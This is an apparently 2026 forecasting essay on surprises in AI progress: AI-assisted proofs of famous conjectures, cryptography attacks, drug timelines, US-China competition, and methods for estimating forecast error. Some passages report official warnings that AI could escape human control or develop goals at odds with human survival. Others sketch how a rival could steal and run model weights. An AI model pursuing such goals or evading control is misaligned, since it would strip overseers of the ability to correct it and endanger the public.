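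The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. It states that certain points where the function equals zero all lie on one line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model for about six weeks and released 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists confirmed the proof the next day and checked that it proves the statement Riemann made.

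In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt on the same problem, during which Claude improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair reading of the August result, but it gave readers little idea of what would happen over the next three months.

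The December result disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers by an internal OpenAI model. The papers construct spaces that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

### Who saw it coming

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called the solution of major conjectures "a distant prospect". The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, a surprisal of 3.8 bits.

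The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even though the Navier–Stokes problem had already been solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

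Forecasters came closer when the question had no date in it. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question, asked only whether AI would solve the next problem before people did. In November 2025, its 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%, so a "yes" would carry just 1.4 bits of surprise. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may resolve long after the mathematics is settled.

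According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". That October, *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) made a more detailed argument, suggesting that AI might need only to reason reliably for much longer, without any new kind of ability, to move from school competitions to research.

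*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* made a similar prediction in May 2026, after an OpenAI model settled a well-known problem in geometry. Its author, a mathematician, expected AI to solve many problems that nobody could dismiss afterwards as easy. The author pictured finding a proof as a search through possible hints. If AI could find only proofs that need a few hints,
that limit would last only as long as AI searched much less efficiently than people, who also find long sequences of hints hard.

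Even in July, mathematicians disagreed about whether AI would surpass them. A reporter interviewed more than 20 of them that month for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, thought AI would "very shortly" be better than professionals at their current work, while a fair number of the others expected it to remain a helper.

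### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians can check an answer by machine and try again at little cost, all without a laboratory. Each of these conditions makes the others more useful. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. Real attempts repeat the same mistakes, so the chance of success rises more slowly than this. Without a reliable check, someone would also have to find the one correct proof among a hundred plausible ones.

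Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes an early case in which a team tried a Google system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23 of them and matched it on another 36. An expert might have found any one of these improvements in a few months, but no expert would have worked through all 67 problems.

Many forecasters expected AI to do much better on hard exercises with known answers than on real discoveries. Todd gives this as one reason for his 7%. The success rates suggest they were right. In autumn 2026, the best public models scored about 90% or more on FrontierMath's hardest exercises. But according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had helped to solve only ten of the 49 open problems in a related collection, including five it solved on its own. OpenAI's October model solved or made progress on about 9%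 of its list.

Forecasters wrongly assumed that a low success rate meant a long wait. Nine per cent of 4,000 problems is several hundred results, and OpenAI released them in a single day. A human mathematician with the same success rate would take decades to produce as many.

Forecasters may also have overestimated how many problems need a new idea. The October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that proof used many familiar ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to him at first glance.

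Some of the sceptics' arguments still hold. Alpöge chose the approach that led to the Riemann proof before Claude overtook him. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that the creative core of mathematics is finding and understanding concepts, which a list of solved problems doesn't measure. It is also unclear how far AI's mathematical ability carries over to subjects where machines can't check the answers.

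| Field | Can a computer check the answer? | Need to wait for the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, once the proof is in Lean | None |
| Cryptography | Usually | None, except for attacks that need a quantum computer |
| Fundamental physics | Only against logic and existing data | Years or decades for a new experiment |
| Medicine | No | Years for each trial |

### A broken cipher

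AI should advance cryptography almost as fast as it advances mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because large quantum computers could break the ciphers most people use now. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

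The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, if the number of steps is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, a problem of size 1,024 takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. That is still too many to run, so an attack can be an enormous advance in theory but useless in practice.

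In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The group expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

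Unpublished weaknesses may matter more. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) describes separate discoveries about cryptography now in use. The discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries point to a narrow flaw or the start of something worse.

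AI has already helped people attack an older cipher, RSA, by adapting existing software. RSA is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the public factoring record, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, rose to 862 and then 896 bits within 16 days in September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, warned that many organisations with large computing fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. Most websites use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are vastly harder to factor.

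A practical break in a widely used cipher before 2036 is a serious possibility. The public might learn of it late, since an attacker gains most by keeping the break secret. A warning sign would be a standards body suddenly bringing forward the deadline for abandoning a cipher. AI could also make cryptography stronger by proving that some systems are safe and finding flaws in others before anyone relies on them.

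### Medicine may stay slow

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That would require much faster experiments as well as better ideas.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows how long it takes to gather good evidence. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's scan. In the other, AI assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

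The trial mainly measured how many cancers appeared between screenings. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years for any missed cancers to appear, which faster AI would not have shortened. By the time they published, in January 2026, the software was several years old.

New drugs take even longer, according to the 2011–2020 averages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, a report by the trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021).

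| Stage | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory approval | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% |

If trials and approval take about ten and a half years, a drug that enters trials in December 2026 would be approved in mid-2037. Even if AI designed the drug in an afternoon, it would not be approved by the end of 2036. If AI picked better targets and doubled the success rate in phase 2, about 16% of drugs entering trials would be approved instead of 8%, but each would take as long as before. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to raise the number of successful drugs sooner than it shortens the time each one takes.

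Drugs can be developed faster than these averages, though. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's genome being published, because governments paid for factories early, companies overlapped their trials, and infections were common enough for trials to produce results quickly. Regulators could allow similar shortcuts for other diseases. Drug development could stay slow over the next decade without anything unusual happening, which would disappoint Amodei. Speeding it up would probably require new rules, and the first sign would be a regulator accepting a computer model in place of part of a trial.

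### A new theory in physics

The Yang–Mills proof concerns a theory physicists already had. A new theory, such as one that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, would be a much bigger surprise. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it would be 12 years before AI could work out the physical laws of a simulated world by spending time in it. The laws of the real world are harder to work out, because nobody can restart it or look up the answer.

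Physicists accept a theory faster when they already have the data to test it. Albert Einstein's general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit as soon as he finished it in 1915. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, because they first had to build a machine that could find it. AI can search for theories at low cost and test each one against old measurements. It could therefore produce a convincing theory by 2036 if that theory explained numbers physicists can now only measure, such as particle masses.

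The more likely disappointment is that AI will produce many physics theories that fit everything known and differ only in predictions that no experiment can test. Physicists would then have no way to choose among them.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics already has a version of this problem. Reading 17 million lines of Lean at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 working years. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of his own proof. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford is quoted as calling it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

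Brian Conrad, a mathematician quoted in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had published an incomplete proof the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. If Alpöge had waited until he fully understood his proof, a person might have completed one first.

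Mathematicians' understanding may catch up with the proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his description of the central idea, which takes only a few paragraphs. If specialists can teach a short version within a year or two, the delay in understanding will look minor. But if AI keeps proving theorems that rest on other theorems nobody has understood, mathematicians will know more and more facts without knowing why they are true.

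More famous mathematical problems will probably be solved, and a complete halt would now be more surprising than further progress. In September 2026, Andrei Sobolevsky, a mathematician in Moscow, predicted that most or all of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved within five to ten years. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved within about ten weeks.

### Journals and reviewers

Someone has to decide whether each of these results is worth reading. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

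Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. Doubling in two years implies growth of about 3% a month. The cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month is weak evidence.

*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), from the organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the 2027 rules, authors may submit at most five papers, their submissions and names are public, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference drew 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. At three reviews per paper, that is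 about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

Peer review could fail without anyone noticing, as referees pass papers they have hardly read. Mathematics is better protected than most fields because the proof assistant Lean can check proofs, leaving referees to judge whether the results matter. A biologist who receives a hundred plausible papers has no such tool, and repeating even one experiment may take months. If peer review breaks down, it will probably do so first in fields where AI can write a paper in minutes but checking it takes far longer.

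Researchers may also start to publish less of their unfinished work. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on problems close to Navier–Stokes, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* proposes that universities run their own AI consortium, with enforceable protection for unpublished ideas. Without a similar arrangement, researchers with the best ideas may have reason not to share them with the most capable AI tools.

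## How competition between the United States and China could depart from expectations

When a company publishes how it built a model, its rivals abroad can use the same ideas. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it built R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, and let anyone download it. A week later, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

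### The DeepSeek surprise

At least one prominent observer changed his mind about China's progress in AI before DeepSeek released R1. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said the United States was two or three years ahead of China. That December he said on American television that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, and he named DeepSeek.

Evidence of DeepSeek's progress was public before it released R1. In November 2024, DeepSeek let people try a preview of its reasoning model. In December it released V3, the general model on which it built R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found V3 within 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

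DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by having the model write several answers to each problem, comparing them using fixed rules, and training it towards the better ones. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) notes that this needed neither labelled data nor a second model as a critic. DeepSeek later reported that this stage cost about $294,000. According to Epoch AI, R1 took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

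Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most popular in Apple's store, and that Nvidia's shares fell almost 20%. Large American technology companies temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in combined value because investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

The technological surprise was how quickly R1 appeared. DeepSeek released it four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, whereas Schmidt's estimate had implied a gap of years. The fall in share prices mostly reflected surprise at how much attention DeepSeek was getting. Shares fell a week after R1's release and a month after the V3 report. Little about DeepSeek's methods became public in the last few days before the fall, but huge numbers of people had begun trying the app. Many also unfairly compared the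 $5.6 million cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets.

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people hailed it as another DeepSeek moment. The model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, as thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*, so anyone following that trend had no reason to be surprised.

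### Why measures of the gap disagree

Depending on the measure, China is almost level with the United States or far behind.

| What is compared | Date | China's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on the best models' answers | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Benchmark scores of open-weight and closed models | December 2026 | Three months |
| Cybersecurity scores of open-weight and closed models | October 2026 | Six to seven months |
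| Computing power of two very large data centres | November 2026 | 93% |

The 2.7% gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. That percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any vote changing.

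On a chess-style scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of votes:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, a 39-point lead corresponds to an expected 56% share of the votes. Many everyday questions are easy for both models, so the vote share can understate the difference between them on hard work. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies may adapt their models to Arena.

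Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how many days open-weight models are behind closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he uses one fixed version of a benchmark index and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro came out, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

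This method probably understates the gap a little, because American companies may have been able to reach K3.1 Pro's level some time before they released Fable 5.1. Counting from the last American model below that level would overstate the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers tests of two older Chinese models by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On a single test of finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's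 Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Tests that developers can see in advance tend to make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

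Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which leaves a 93% gap in equipment. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove and hence how much power the site could use, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

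Horinger's capacity in August 2026 was almost exactly that of the largest data centre known to Epoch AI in August 2024, which puts China two years behind in the capacity of single data centres, though not necessarily in total capacity. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about thirty times what Horinger holds.

China trails America by much less in AI models than in data centres, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation. The actual lead is about six and a half months.

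Six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far China's best public models trail America's. The gap between the best models overall is probably larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

### China takes the lead

By simple extrapolation, open-weight models would overtake closed models within a year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports calculations by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models on METR's time horizons, but their horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The 4.4-month delay is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open-weight models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, so they would catch up after about 11 months, around August 2027.

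That forecast is weak because leading is harder than catching up. A company that is behind can distil stronger models and copy methods that others have shown to work, but once it catches up it has no one left to copy.

A lasting Chinese lead would have to come from something else, such as efficiency. Chinese companies have had to get more from fewer chips, and their models are cheap to use. According to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, DeepSeek's best system cost $0.04 per task in one set of tests in July 2026, compared with $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American companies can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency would put China ahead only if its companies kept their best methods secret or found ones that worked poorly on American hardware.

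Energy is the other possible source of surprise. Heffernan argues in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that energy will decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. With plenty of electricity, China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis describes a Huawei system that links 384 chips, about five times as many as Nvidia's equivalent. Each chip has a third of the performance of Nvidia's, but the whole system has almost twice the computing power.

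The argument fails for now because China lacks the chips to use the electricity it has, so building more power stations would not help companies that are waiting for chips. By Heffernan's own estimate, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

The American lead could end in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's first AI chip with stacked layers of circuits will arrive in 2030, and that China won't be able to make the most advanced chip-printing machines until after that. If both efforts succeed while American data centres are still waiting for electricity, China could lead by 2036. A Chinese lead before 2030 would be a much bigger surprise. The best early sign would be a Chinese company training a model close to the frontier entirely on Chinese chips and memory.

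### The gap widens

America's advantage in chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

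The United States has had far more computing power than China for years, yet Epoch AI's index shows Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More chips would widen that gap only if computing power mattered more than it has so far.

America's lead over China in AI might grow if AI takes over more of AI research. American companies could then use extra chips to run more AI researchers. They could also keep their strongest models for internal use, which would leave Chinese companies with no recent American models to distil. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the end of distillation alone would roughly double America's lead to 13 months.

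The difference in capability between American and Chinese models can also grow while the delay between them stays constant. thezvi writes that Chinese models are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". With a six-month delay, American models would be 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones if AI capability doubles every 12 months, but 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every four.

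Money may matter as much as chips. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs figures that put 2026 capital spending at about $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for further investment. Comparisons of private investment exaggerate the difference, though. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, but the Chinese figure leaves out government funds that spent an estimated $912 billion across all industries from 2000 to 2023.

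The United States is more likely to widen its lead moderately by 2030 than to lose it to China. Two or three Chinese models in a row that fell below China's own trend would be better evidence of a widening lead than one spectacular American model.

### Export rules or chip supplies change suddenly

A US decision to allow chip sales could add more to China's computing power than years of chip production by Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would add the equivalent of about three million H100s and roughly double China's total.

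Beijing would also have to let Chinese companies buy American chips. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. A forecaster who considers only whether Washington will allow sales could therefore predict the rule correctly and still misjudge how many chips Chinese companies buy.

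The rules could also become much tighter. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. China now gets some of its computing power from smuggled chips and from chips rented abroad. Moonshot has been accused of training on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, though China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If the United States cut off these sources, the effect would depend on how much Chinese companies had been using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government can't know this without making cloud companies identify their customers.

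A crisis over Taiwan would be far more disruptive. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC began production in the United States in 2025, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan would stop new chips from reaching American data centres within weeks or months, once companies had used up their stocks. Existing data centres would keep running, but the growth that forecasts take for granted would stop. China would lose its supply of imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, since TSMC makes those too, but Huawei could keep making its newest chips in China. China still wouldn't overtake the United States quickly. A year of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate would add about a third to China's computing power, but would equal only about two weeks of Nvidia's output before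 the blockade.

Nobody has a reliable base rate for such a crisis, but small annual risks add up. A 1% annual chance comes to about 10% over a decade, and a 3% annual chance to about 26%.

### Stolen weights and closed releases

Stealing a copy of an American company's best model would close the gap in a day. The thief would have to get into the company's network, send out a very large file unnoticed, and find enough chips to run the model. The file's size is a modest obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in three and a half hours. Running a model that large is harder, since each working copy of Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips.

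A stolen model would also become outdated. If its developer kept improving its models at the same pace, the thief would be as far behind as before within months, unless it used the stolen model to speed up its own research. Both sides would have reasons to keep the theft quiet, so it might never become public, and outsiders might see only an unexpectedly good Chinese model.

Chinese companies could also stop giving their best models away. In August 2026 Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A serious attack using such a model could lead Beijing to restrict releases. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold models, as Moonshot is preparing to sell shares and investors will want revenue.

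Chinese companies might keep releasing open models because openness has won them users. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of Chinese models tripled in June 2026, while use of American ones rose by two-thirds. If the companies stopped, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date. The best American open alternative, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind closed models when it came out.

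### The two governments agree on limits

Official language about AI changed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Donald Trump brushed off safety warnings, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. Beijing dismissed some of the same warnings as "fearmongering". But China's new safety framework, published that month, warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that worried American researchers.

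The language became stronger in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Three days later, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. On 20 November Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

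None of this is a commitment to slow down. The *Qiushi* essay didn't call for one and may express only the journal's view, and China's record of the meeting gives little detail. The point about military decisions resembles an earlier understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* cites that understanding as a foundation for a binding agreement.

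A real agreement would have to define what it limits, let each side check the other, and hold even when one side thought it could win by cheating. Satellites can help with checking, as the Horinger estimate shows, but they can't show what the chips are computing. The side that is behind also has a reason to refuse an agreement. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks".

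A joint statement or an emergency hotline between the United States and China would be a mild surprise, while binding limits on AI training would be a large one. The first sign of such limits would be technical negotiators discussing thresholds and inspections. A frightening accident could make these talks move much faster.

### Why political turns are harder to forecast

Technical trends result from the work of thousands of people, so one person's change of mind rarely affects them. But an export licence or a summit agreement can depend on two or three people, who may not have decided yet.

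Governments also hide their plans. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why Japan's attack in 1941 surprised the United States, even though the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic code. She concluded that American officials had plenty of relevant signals, but these were mixed with a mass of irrelevant or misleading ones. Many signals pointed to an attack somewhere else, and the relevant ones stood out only in hindsight. Japan added to the confusion through deception. Its fleet also had orders to turn back if negotiations succeeded, so even someone who knew the plan couldn't have been certain of the attack.

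Deception makes evidence less informative. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a government is preparing a blockade. If large naval exercises are 90% likely when it is and 30% likely when it isn't, seeing them should raise the estimate to 25%. If the government holds exercises so often that they are 80% likely even when it isn't preparing a blockade, the estimate should rise only to 11%. Deception is less of a problem when analysts count chips, although owners may hide them.

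Superforecasters built their reputations on geopolitics, so at least some political events can be predicted. But most of their questions covered months rather than a decade, and they only forecast events that someone had thought to ask about. A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* finds warning easier than forecasting, because a warning only has to identify a vulnerability or a possibility, while a forecast has to include its likelihood. For example, a cloud company can work out how long it could operate without new chips from Taiwan even if it doesn't know how likely a blockade is.

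## Estimating how much surprise to allow for

Even a company that knows all its vulnerabilities can't prepare for every possible shock. To choose which ones to prepare for, it needs some idea of how likely surprises are and how large they could be. Forecasters have four methods of estimating this, which need different records and fail under different conditions.

### Past errors

The simplest method assumes that forecasts will be about as wrong in future as they were before. It needs old forecasts of similar quantities, all made equally far ahead, and their outcomes. The steps are:

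1. Work out each error, as a percentage for most quantities, as the logarithm of a ratio for prices, or in log-odds for test scores.
2. Square the errors, average them and take the square root. This gives the typical error.
3. Multiply the typical error by 1.28 for an 80% interval or by 1.64 for a 90% interval, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.
4. Put the result on both sides of today's forecast.

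In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested this approach on the US government's yearly energy outlook, which dates back to 1982. They measured the early outlooks' errors for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales, and checked the resulting ranges against what happened from 2002 to 2015. Of the four methods they compared, a bell curve with the same spread as the past errors was the best for nine quantities and the best or second best for 14. The outlook's own high and low scenarios did much worse, with only 13.7% of outcomes falling between them. The government doesn't present those scenarios as a probability range, but readers can easily mistake them for one.

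The ranges differ greatly between quantities. For natural gas prices five years ahead, the typical error is 0.61 in logarithms, so a hypothetical forecast of $5 has an 80% interval from about $2.30 to $10.90. For electricity sales, the interval extends only about 6% either way.

Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting each forecast for its past bias. This improved the forecast for only two of the 18 quantities, because the direction of the errors kept changing. If AI forecasters raise their estimates to correct for recent misses, their errors could change direction too.

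For AI, the record is tiny. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed includes only four median forecasts of percentage scores about a year ahead. In log-odds, the outcome minus the forecast was −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.03 on FrontierMath, 0.57 on OSWorld and 1.03 on Cybench, so the typical error is 0.65. For a forecast that a benchmark score will be 50% in a year, that error gives an 80% interval of 30% to 70%. The usual correction for having only four errors widens the interval to between 27% and 73%.

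Even that is probably too narrow. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath, and the actual result was 94%. That is an error of 3.5 in log-odds, though corrections to the benchmark account for part of it. Adding this error to the other four raises the typical error to 1.7 and widens the uncorrected interval to about 10% to 90%. There is too little data to estimate the interval reliably if one more forecast can change it this much.

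None of these benchmarks is five years old, so they have no record for longer periods. In the energy outlook, typical errors for both gas prices and electricity sales were nearly three times as large at five years as at one. If errors about AI grew in the same way, even the original four would give an interval of roughly 9% to 91% for a five-year forecast of 50%. The survey had only one revenue question, and a spread can't be calculated from a single error. Of the respondents' 80% intervals for that question, 58% contained the outcome.

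Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, prove that with enough data, prediction intervals based on past forecast errors work on average even if the forecasts are biased. In their simulations and their study of exchange rates, the method was fairly reliable with samples larger than 120. But it requires the process behind the data to stay much the same. AI progress sped up in 2024, so older errors may be a poor guide to future ones, and more recent errors mostly reflect the same burst of progress.

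### Many unlikely events

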